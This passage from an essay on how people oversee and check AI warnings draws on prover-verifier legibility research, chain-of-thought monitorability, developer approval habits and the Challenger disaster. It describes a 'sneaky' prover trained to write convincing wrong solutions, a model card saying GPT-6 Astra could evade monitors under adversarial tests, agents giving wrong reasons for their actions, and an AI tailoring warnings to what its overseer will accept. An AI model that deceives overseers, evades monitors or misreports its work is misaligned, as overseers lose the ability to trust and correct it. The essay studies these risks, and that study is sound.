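Teaching takes up scarce experts' time. The alternative is to change how the AI writes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old.

OpenAI researchers first rewarded a model only for getting the right answers to school mathematics problems, without training it to be easy to follow. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's summary, they made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained versions of the model. Their accuracy fell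 most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

The remedy uses two models. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train a verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, including some by provers from earlier rounds, until it gives the correct ones higher scores.
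2. They tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", chosen at random for each problem. They reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. They add the new solutions to the mixture and train a fresh verifier on it.

The reward rule that worked best prioritized convincing the verifier. Let s be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem. If s is positive, the prover receives +s for a solution that suits its role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and −s for one that doesn't. If s is zero or less, the prover receives −1 whether or not the solution suits its role. For example, if a wrong solution scores 0.6 above average, the sneaky prover receives +0.6 for it and the helpful prover receives −0.6. Kirchner and colleagues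 also tried a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't suit the role, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two provers developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. It ended up about as easy to check as the original model and much better at mathematics, but less accurate than the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated it, because they made the prover use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it.

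The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to spot. Early in training it made several obvious errors in a solution, but later it might make one small mistake in turning a sentence into an equation. People caught these wrong solutions less often as training went on, although the researchers say this part of the human study had design flaws. The two provers are one network with different instructions, so the training that made its honest solutions easier to check also taught it to write more convincing wrong ones. If Prince didn't know which instruction Cora was following, he would need the trained verifier as well as the clear prose.

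The results also depended on how much weaker the verifier was. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth as much, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor settings, but they suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check anything. If the same is true of people, this method might stop helping overseers once the AI is far enough ahead of them.

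It also requires problems with known answers. Cora could practise on settled questions about soil, and her clear style might carry over to the twenty-year forecast. But Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of easy mathematics problems, so they didn't test whether legibility carries over to other subjects. They also warn that some conclusions are hard to justify in words. People easily recognise a face but can't explain how they know whose it is, and Cora may recognise dangerous soil in the same way.

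Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explaining how a model reasoned, and they think a solution can have either property without the other. A legible solution lets people check the answer "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Legibility is usually enough in mathematics, since a valid proof is valid however someone found it. It would also be enough for the glass column of soil, because if the test is sound, it doesn't matter how Cora thought of it. If she had no such test and relied only on the pattern in the soil records, Prince would want to know that, because a polished argument about groundwater would hide that the forecast was only as good as the pattern.

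### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason however it likes and training a second to turn the first model's work into a clear justification. They thought this might lose less accuracy. They also feared that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could teach it to hide its intentions.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) kept one model fixed as the solver and trained another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The system kept its accuracy because the solver didn't change. The solutions looked more legible, but the researchers left tests with human readers for future work. They suggested that the legibility tax might also arise because the earlier prover couldn't reason privately before writing its proof.

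Cora's journal is similarly divided, with her thinking in the main entries and explanations for Prince in another section. This division has a drawback for warnings, because a translator can accurately reproduce the solver's written solution even if that solution omits what actually produced the answer. If Prince reads only the explanations, he also depends on whoever checks them against the main entries.

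An overseer who can't understand an AI's warning might learn more by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a concept from computer science, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept it. If each question has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, the claim has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected through ten independent questions, even if the verifier could never have found the proof alone.

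*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines whether such guarantees hold when the verifier is a person and the prover is a language model. A person may misjudge even a prescribed check, and an honest model may answer a fair question poorly. Zhang and Sedoc's earlier work on the same idea assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds.

Prince's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he has misunderstood Cora's answers in a way that would lead him to accept any of them. He would then accept a false claim about 10.1% of the time after asking ten questions, and still 10% of the time after asking a thousand. He would do better to have a soil scientist ask some of the questions, because she would probably misunderstand different things.

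### Evidence without a verdict

Clear reasons can also make people worse at recognising unsafe plans. In their safety tasks, Shi and colleagues had some raters judge whether a detailed plan for an AI agent was unsafe. People working alone recognised unsafe plans 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw three candidate answers from an AI, each with a short reason, and 84.9% for those who had an AI split up the task. Both groups with AI help were better at recognising safe plans. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the help may have made people readier to approve plans, including dangerous ones.

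Shi and colleagues note that explanations can lead people to accept wrong recommendations, and that showing a model's confidence can encourage people to defer to the model. They therefore hid the model's confidence, but raters still saw its answers before giving their own.

In a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues extended, raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its label, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and evidence, their trust in the AI better matched how trustworthy it was. This is encouraging because the AI still found the relevant material, while the raters had to reach the conclusion themselves.

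Cora could do the same with the kidney disease. She could give Prince the town's medical records and studies of people exposed to the by-product elsewhere, and ask how many extra cases he expected. If he answered two a year, she would know that he had missed something and could ask how he reached that number. If he answered about ten, he would have reached her forecast through reasoning he understood.

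This works best when the evidence is easier to interpret than the question is to answer. A fact-checker who wants to know when a bridge opened may find the date in the first search result. But Prince could look at a thousand soil records and see no pattern, because he lacks the concept that connects them. Without Cora's verdict, he would probably conclude that the factory was safe.

Cora may also give Prince a verdict through her choice of evidence. If she showed him only towns where people fell ill, he would reach her conclusion without her stating it, and he might trust it more because it felt like his own. He could ask to see every comparable town, but she would still have to decide which towns were comparable.

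Cora couldn't give Prince only the evidence, because the warn-then-comply policy requires a warning. After he made his own forecast, she would still have to tell him hers.

### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

Some AI systems write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over AI agents.

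In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The model card, quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought compared with previous models. According to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI measures monitorability by how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour appears in its chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers tested the model both under ordinary conditions and while trying to get it to evade the monitors.

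In its safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though these findings came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to do so. It also said that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions, and that it had seen no evidence of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. So the report shows that one check has become weaker, but it doesn't show that the model misbehaves more.

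Written reasoning matters to someone checking a warning because it is one of the few places where a slant might show. Suppose one in ten of Cora's warnings is slanted, and Prince's staff catch 80% of the slanted ones by reading her reasoning and never raise a false alarm. A warning that passes then has about a 2% chance of being slanted. If they caught only 30%, the chance would be about 7%. Prince would see the same clean report in both cases, so he would need to know the catch rate to decide how much to trust a warning that passed.

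Even a perfectly monitorable AI could give him a false warning. Monitors look for misbehaviour, and if Cora had made an honest mistake about the soil, her reasoning would contain nothing suspicious. Someone would have to follow her argument to find the mistake, which is much harder than noticing a suspicious sentence because it requires understanding microbes.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen without appearing as text. Several AI safety experts were worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could see none of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even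 if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

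## Medical alerts, consent forms and the Challenger launch

People also ignore or misunderstand warnings that have nothing to do with AI, and some of these cases are well documented. Hospitals log the alerts that doctors get from prescribing software. Researchers question people who have signed consent forms. A presidential commission took testimony from the people who argued about launching the space shuttle Challenger the night before it broke apart. Unlike most of the experiments, these cases had real consequences, and nobody needed superhuman knowledge to understand the warnings.

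### Prescribing alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it reacts badly with another drug. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert. This resembles the warn-then-comply policy, except that the software usually has less information than the doctor.

Numerous studies have reported that doctors override a great many of these alerts, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020). One of the highest rates comes from two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Their software produced 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medications, and doctors overrode 95% of the alerts. Patients staying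 in hospital accounted for most of the burden, with 323 alerts for every 100 medications. At that rate, a doctor who ordered 40 medications in a day would see about 129 alerts, and spending 20 seconds on each would take her 43 minutes.

Removing unimportant alerts seems to help, but not enough to make people accept most of the rest. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened their drug-interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones. Between 2009 and 2011 the software produced 24,849 alerts, and prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. They considered 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at greater risk of harms such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

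If the same proportions held for every override, and every accepted alert deserved acceptance, prescribers would rightly accept 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly dismiss 41 and wrongly dismiss 19. Accepting all 100 would avoid the 19 mistakes but cause 41 unnecessary changes to people's treatment. So prescribers' judgement would do more good than harm only if missing a real danger were less than about twice as bad as changing a prescription needlessly. As with Prince's 1,000 orders, whether a human check helps depends on how bad the worst mistakes are. Prescribers who override less often may also do it more carefully, so 19 is probably too high for the whole group.

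The share of alerts that are worth heeding is called their precision. Low precision takes up doctors' time and gives them less reason to read the next alert. A doctor who has rightly dismissed 19 of the last 20 alerts has good reason to think the next one will be useless too. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that the number of alerts may lead doctors to override important ones along with the rest. The wrong drug can give an allergic patient anything from hives to anaphylactic shock, yet in the Saudi hospitals, overrides of drug allergy alerts were among those that reviewers most often judged inappropriate. That fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't vary the number of alerts.

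Under Harms's rule that an AI should check with its principal only when the stakes are high, Cora would give fewer warnings, and Prince might read them more carefully. But Cora would decide beforehand which harms were too small to mention.

The logs also show little about why people went ahead. The Saudi records contain no reason for 37.7% of the overrides. A doctor who knew that her patient had taken both drugs safely for years would leave the same record as one who clicked without reading. Prince's confirmations would be just as ambiguous, and so are the approvals people now give to AI agents' actions.

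### What a signature on a consent form shows

A doctor who reads a drug alert can usually understand it. Volunteers in clinical trials often don't understand what they have agreed to, even though researchers must first explain the trial and ask them to sign a consent form. Among other things, volunteers need to know that chance decides who gets which treatment (randomisation) and that some people may get a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient.

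*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that tested participants' understanding. About three-quarters of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time (75.8%), that taking part was voluntary (74.7%) and what kind of study they had joined (74.7%). They had far more trouble with randomisation and placebo. *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial*, a later study, summarises the analysis as showing that participants did not understand either concept and that this had not changed in 30 years.

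Even the better figures don't show how many people understood everything. If a quarter of a group misunderstands each of three points, the share who understand all three could be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters, depending on how much the mistakes overlap. *The reality of informed consent*, a later review, concluded that only a small minority of patients had a clear and accurate understanding of every aspect of their consent. Patients had particular difficulty with placebos, randomisation, safety, risks and side effects.

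Most patients in the lung cancer trial did not show that they understood randomisation, although the idea is as simple as a coin toss. Several thought that their allocation depended on a clinical assessment. Patients and members of the public had helped to design the trial's materials, so careless writing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People are used to doctors choosing a treatment to suit them, and a sentence about chance may not change that expectation. Prince would make the same sort of mistake if he heard that the soil would change and still expected the wells to show the damage in time.

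Simpler wording may not help people who don't read it. *The Definition of Placebo in the Informed Consent Forms of Clinical Trials* cites a trial in which a more readable form did not improve comprehension, and suggests this may be because up to 69% of participants sign without reading. A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone read the form, and weaker evidence that they understood it. A participant who expected the new drug may not know why they received a placebo instead.

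Researchers learned how little people understood by asking them questions, which takes a few minutes. Some participants may have understood the form when they signed it but forgotten it by the time they were asked, so the surveys could understate what people knew when they signed. The surveys still support having Cora question Prince before she acts, instead of relying on his assurance that he understands.

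### The night before the Challenger launch

Two booster rockets helped lift each space shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The rings were nearly 38 feet around and a quarter of an inch thick. If the primary ring sealed too slowly, gas could get past it, which the engineers called blow-by, leaving only the secondary ring to hold the gas in.

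In January 1985, after unusually cold weather, a shuttle flew with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Engineers who took the boosters apart found that gas had passed the primary ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Arnold Thompson, a Thiokol engineer, then squeezed a ring between two metal plates and moved the plates slightly apart to imitate a joint opening at launch. At 100°F the ring never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

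On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature between 26°F and 29°F for the launch of Challenger the next morning. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) uses participants' testimony to reconstruct what happened next. A first telephone conference began at 5:45 that evening. On that call, Judson Lovingood, a manager at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard Thiokol recommend a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only some questions that the right people should look into.

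A second conference began at about 8:45. Thiokol's engineers had faxed 13 charts to NASA, several written by hand that evening. The engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold rubber hardens, so sealing the joint with it would be like plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. The primary ring would take longer to seal, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to work. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do so. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

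NASA's managers challenged the evidence. Someone pointed out that a shuttle launched in October 1985 with its rings at 75°F had also suffered blow-by, so cold didn't seem to distinguish the bad flights. Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware, replied that the colder flight had been much worse, but he had no more data to show. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the agency had accepted since 1982 that a joint might depend on one ring, and that nothing in the charts changed the case for flying. He also cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint.

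Mulloy also objected to Thiokol's timing, arguing that NASA had no rule about joint temperature, that the shuttle had flown 24 times without one, and that a 53°F limit might prevent launches until April. He later testified that he had probably said something like this, but did not say exactly when. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at the same NASA centre, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it.

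### How Thiokol reversed its advice

Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about 30. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. According to Boisjoly, he and Thompson each stopped when they saw they weren't getting through.

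Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as any had lost so far and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary one failed. At about 11 o'clock Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

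The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's comments had made much difference to him.

Lund's explanation is the most relevant to warnings from an AI. NASA normally made Thiokol prove that a rocket was ready to fly. He testified that he and his colleagues ended up trying to prove that evening that it would fail, and that they "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

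Nobody could have proved before the launch that the engineers' warning was right. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the records of 23 earlier launches to estimate the danger at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger took off. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more. At 13%, five launches in that cold would have had about an even chance of all succeeding. Each success would have made the engineers seem too cautious, although they were right about the risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, compared earlier flights with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette, because NASA took each safe return as a reason to worry less.

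Postponing the launch until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced the estimated probability to about 2%. On those figures, a delay was worthwhile if it cost less than 11% of what NASA would lose with the shuttle and its crew. The estimate for the actual launch temperature is uncertain, because the coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F and the statisticians had to assume that the trend continued for another 22 degrees.

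A 2% risk is also very high, which suggests that Thiokol's proposed limit of 53°F would not have made the shuttle safe. The engineers didn't think it would. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) write that the engineers believed no shuttle should fly until someone had found the cause of the problem and fixed it. But in August 1985 NASA had decided to keep flying while engineers redesigned the joint. The engineers felt they couldn't reopen the question, so they asked for a temperature limit instead. The managers therefore heard a milder warning than the engineers thought was justified. An AI that tailored its warnings to what its overseer seemed willing to accept could give the overseer the same false impression, even if everything it said was true.

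The commission found that even the milder warning reached few people outside the conference. At five in the morning, Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of the NASA centre, that some people at Thiokol had been worried and that the matter was resolved. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. The launch director and the two officials in charge of the shuttle programme said they had known nothing about Thiokol's objections.

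The danger of cold had dropped out of NASA's paperwork in the same way a year earlier. According to the Rogers Commission, an 18-page briefing after the January 1985 flight stated that low temperature made blow-by more likely. By the top level of review, the briefing had shrunk to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, thinks the engineers had the right theory but presented it badly. In *Visual Explanations*, he points out that their charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, one cold and one warm, and for some ground-test rockets. Both flights had suffered blow-by, so it was easy to reply that blow-by happened at any temperature. The charts left out the flights without damage, so nobody could see what difference the cold made.

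Tufte put all the flights in order of temperature and scored each for damage. Every flight below 66°F had damaged rings, and most of the warmer ones had none. The commission's earlier, similar count found ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The seven damaged flights alone show no such pattern, because they are spread between 53°F and 75°F.

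Accounts differ about whether the people on the call were looking at a graph when they made that mistake. Cherry's university handout, *Challenger*, reprints the opening of the 1989 statistical article, which says that a plot of the damaged flights alone played an important part in the discussion. That is hard to reconcile with Tufte's observation that the charts contained only two flight temperatures. The commission says that the managers compared only the damaged flights, but does not say what they were looking at.

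Tufte argued that with the right plot or table, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Robison and colleagues object that the engineers lacked the data to draw it. Boisjoly, who co-wrote the reply and so has a stake in the matter, had asked for the launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received none of it. The engineers had calculated ring temperatures for only two flights, and they showed both.

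Robison and colleagues also say that the graph measures the wrong things. It combines several kinds of damage into one score for each flight, while the engineers feared one in particular, gas getting past a ring that had not sealed. They add that Tufte mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures. When the cold flight took off in January 1985, the air was 64°F, while the calculated temperature of the rings was 53°F.

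Correcting the second error would change the graph less than Robison and colleagues imply. If the other figures are air temperatures, as they maintain, the flight plotted at 53°F would move to 64°F, and the four coldest flights would still be the same four, all with damage. But the worst damage would no longer be on the coldest flight, so the graph would give less reason to expect disaster at 29°F.

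The reply largely clears the engineers of incompetence, since they could not plot numbers that nobody had given them. It does less to answer the criticism of NASA and Thiokol as organisations. The commission said a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link with cold, and neither organisation had done one.

No one can know whether a better chart would have stopped the launch. The engineers had already persuaded their own managers with their existing charts, and Hardy had said that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers reversed that advice only after NASA refused to accept it. A graph would have given Lund something to show Mulloy, but it would not have proved that the joint would fail, which was the standard Lund thought he had to meet. The launch director testified that he would have called off the launch if he had known about the 53°F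 limit. Hindsight may have influenced his testimony, but if he was right, an accurate report of Thiokol's first recommendation would have been enough to stop the launch.

Low precision cannot explain the failure either. Tufte notes that this was the only time in 12 years that Thiokol had recommended against a launch. NASA's managers had not grown tired of Thiokol's warnings, but they still expected its engineers to prove this one.

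### Advisers who know more than anyone can check

Hospital alerts, consent forms and the Challenger launch show that an accurate warning can fail even when the recipient is an expert and people can understand the subject. Everyone on the Challenger call understood that a joint could leak. They disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough, which is a failure to assess a warning. A few hours' work on data that someone at NASA presumably had might have settled the disagreement.

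It is harder to say how often such warnings fail. The commission questioned people about that evening because the shuttle was lost, and warnings that work rarely lead to hearings. Few people remember that NASA had called off a launch of Challenger that afternoon, before the conference, because of high crosswinds. Wind is easy to measure, and launch officials had agreed in advance on many of the conditions that would stop a flight. Prince could also agree on limits with Cora in advance, but only for the kinds of harm he had already thought of.

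Cora would also be a better messenger than Thiokol's engineers. She could collect all the temperatures, plot every flight, answer the point about the warm flight and estimate the probability within seconds. Some of the failures on record came from missing data, haste and reports that lost their content as they were passed up to senior managers. A capable AI that could speak directly to the person in charge might avoid these failures. It could do less about a manager who wanted proof or had a strong reason to go ahead.

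Prince could still be worse off than NASA despite Cora's advantage in knowledge. Tufte's graph persuades people because they understand what a temperature is, can count the damaged flights and can look up the records. If Cora's forecast depends on the unnamed property of soil microbes, a graph of that property against deaths would mean nothing to Prince unless he already trusted her measurements.

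The hospital figures are an even poorer guide to how often Prince would be right to overrule her. Prescribers often have good reason to dismiss an alert because they have information about the patient that the software lacks. Prince would have some information that Cora lacked, such as which buildings he had emptied, but less of it as she became more capable. The 68.2% figure also depends on reviewers who knew enough medicine to judge which overrides were appropriate. If Cora understood soil better than any person, nobody could judge Prince's decisions in the same way until the harm had happened or failed to happen.

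## AI systems in use and the rules written for them

Software developers now give much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that plan, write and test changes to a program with little help. The developer usually approves the plan, the finished code or particular steps. These approvals resemble Prince's confirmations, except that an experienced developer could understand nearly everything the agent did, given enough time. Developers' habits therefore show how people approve work when understanding it is possible but slow.

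### Shortcuts in approving an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they relied on four shortcuts to get through it:

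- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done;
- treating code as correct if it passed its tests;
- skimming the agent's summaries, explanations and diagrams for anything odd;
- trusting the agent when it worked with something they didn't know.

Tests miss any fault that nobody thought to test for, and someone who checks only the plan will miss any step where the agent departed from it. The agent's explanations may not reveal the departure either. One developer estimated that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions about 10% of the time, and sounded confident anyway.

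The developers' habit of trusting agents on unfamiliar subjects matters most for warnings, because they deferred where they were least able to judge. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Prince might likewise read every sentence of Cora's soil forecast and find it plausible without being able to judge it. Another developer gave two different agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

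Not everyone took shortcuts all the time. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues' decisions would depend on knowing exactly how it worked. Others gave agents free rein on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. They didn't measure how many mistakes got through, and the tasks were fairly small.

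*Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much coding agents may do alone, reports a survey of 21 experienced users of these agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Even so, 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### How overseeing can weaken the overseer

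Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. Their evidence includes the interview study, which Passi also worked on. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. This approval fatigue resembles what may happen to doctors who see too many prescribing alerts. People who let a system do the work also lose practice at doing it themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

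Mitchell and colleagues add that training on users' approval could make this worse. Tired users who accept anything fluent would teach an agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries would make the next users less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, and nobody has yet shown that it happens with agents.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This seems right, but much of their evidence comes from people's own reports or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so the size of the effect on people who oversee agents is uncertain.

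Some of their remedies would suit Prince. One is to ask the overseer, at the moment of approval, what evidence would change their mind. Another is to plant a known error in an agent's work and see whether the overseer catches it. If Prince approved a plan with an obvious planted mistake, that would show how little his approval meant, which the hospital logs could not show about doctors. But whoever plants the mistake has to know it is one, so the method can test Prince's attention but not his understanding of something only Cora knows.

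Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee work if they benefit from its approval. The warn-then-comply policy breaks this rule whenever the principal is also the overseer. Prince wants the factory, and he also decides whether Cora's warning is serious enough to stop it.

### Whether volume or difficulty comes first

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think that the amount of AI work will overwhelm human oversight long before the comprehension gap makes that work too hard for people to follow. They cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said that he barely looks at raw code any more.

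They looked for the effect in more than 2,000 AI-related projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Between early 2024 and the spring of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes.

Those figures suggest that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention. If the amount of code rose to 2.83 times its earlier level and comments per line fell to between 36% and 46% of theirs, the total number of comments would be 1.0 to 1.3 times as high as before. The calculation is rough because it combines a median for contributors with an average for projects. Fewer comments might also mean cleaner code, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive of reduced attention. About 80% of changes without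 detectable AI use still had a review, so counting reviews alone would not have revealed the drop in comments per line.

The claim about volume is plausible for code, because an expert can understand each piece of it. It is less convincing for warnings, since Prince could not understand the forecast about the unnamed property of soil microbes even if he had nothing else to read that week. But volume might still cause trouble first, because Cora would probably give him many ordinary warnings before that one, and by then he might be used to confirming warnings he had only skimmed.

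### How a comprehension audit would run

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test the people responsible for AI research instead of the code or the models. They describe an audit that would run roughly as follows:

1. Independent auditors, who have long-term access to the company and as much expertise as its staff, choose a piece of work. They make some of these choices at random.
2. They study it before telling the team responsible, then call a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to catch up.
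3. At the meeting, which might last 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team has made good what it didn't understand. The team can appeal.

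No one on the team has to understand everything, but someone must understand each important part. The auditors judge what people understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since.

A company wouldn't need to audit everything to discover a general problem. If a share f of its projects would fail, and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

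1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Seventeen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the projects would fail, but a 58% chance if only 5% would. Such audits are good for detecting that a whole organisation has lost track of its work, but they could easily miss the one project that matters most. Auditors can partly make up for this by also choosing projects that look risky.

No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading standards need refining through use. They also expect companies to feel competitive pressure to weaken them.

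An auditor who asked Prince how he would know that the soil was changing would have discovered his mistake about the well tests and could have stopped the project before it did any harm. But the proposal doesn't require people to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what experts in the field generally know. Without that exemption, everybody would fail. A similar exemption for Prince would cover the pattern in the soil records, so he could pass by explaining everything except the reason for the forecast.

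### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can rely on some AI work that nobody has fully understood. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics, many with Lean proofs. A mathematician who doubts one of those proofs can run the kernel on it, but would have to read and follow the argument in a manuscript that has no Lean proof.

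A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, appeared a month later. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that every input at which a particular function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, is a complex number whose real part is 1/2. Whether this is true has consequences for how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 5,900 days. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

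The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and that several checkers had accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that having versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages helps because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The kernel also applies fixed logical rules, whereas an AI model works statistically, so checking a proof with the kernel is quite different from asking one AI to check another's work.

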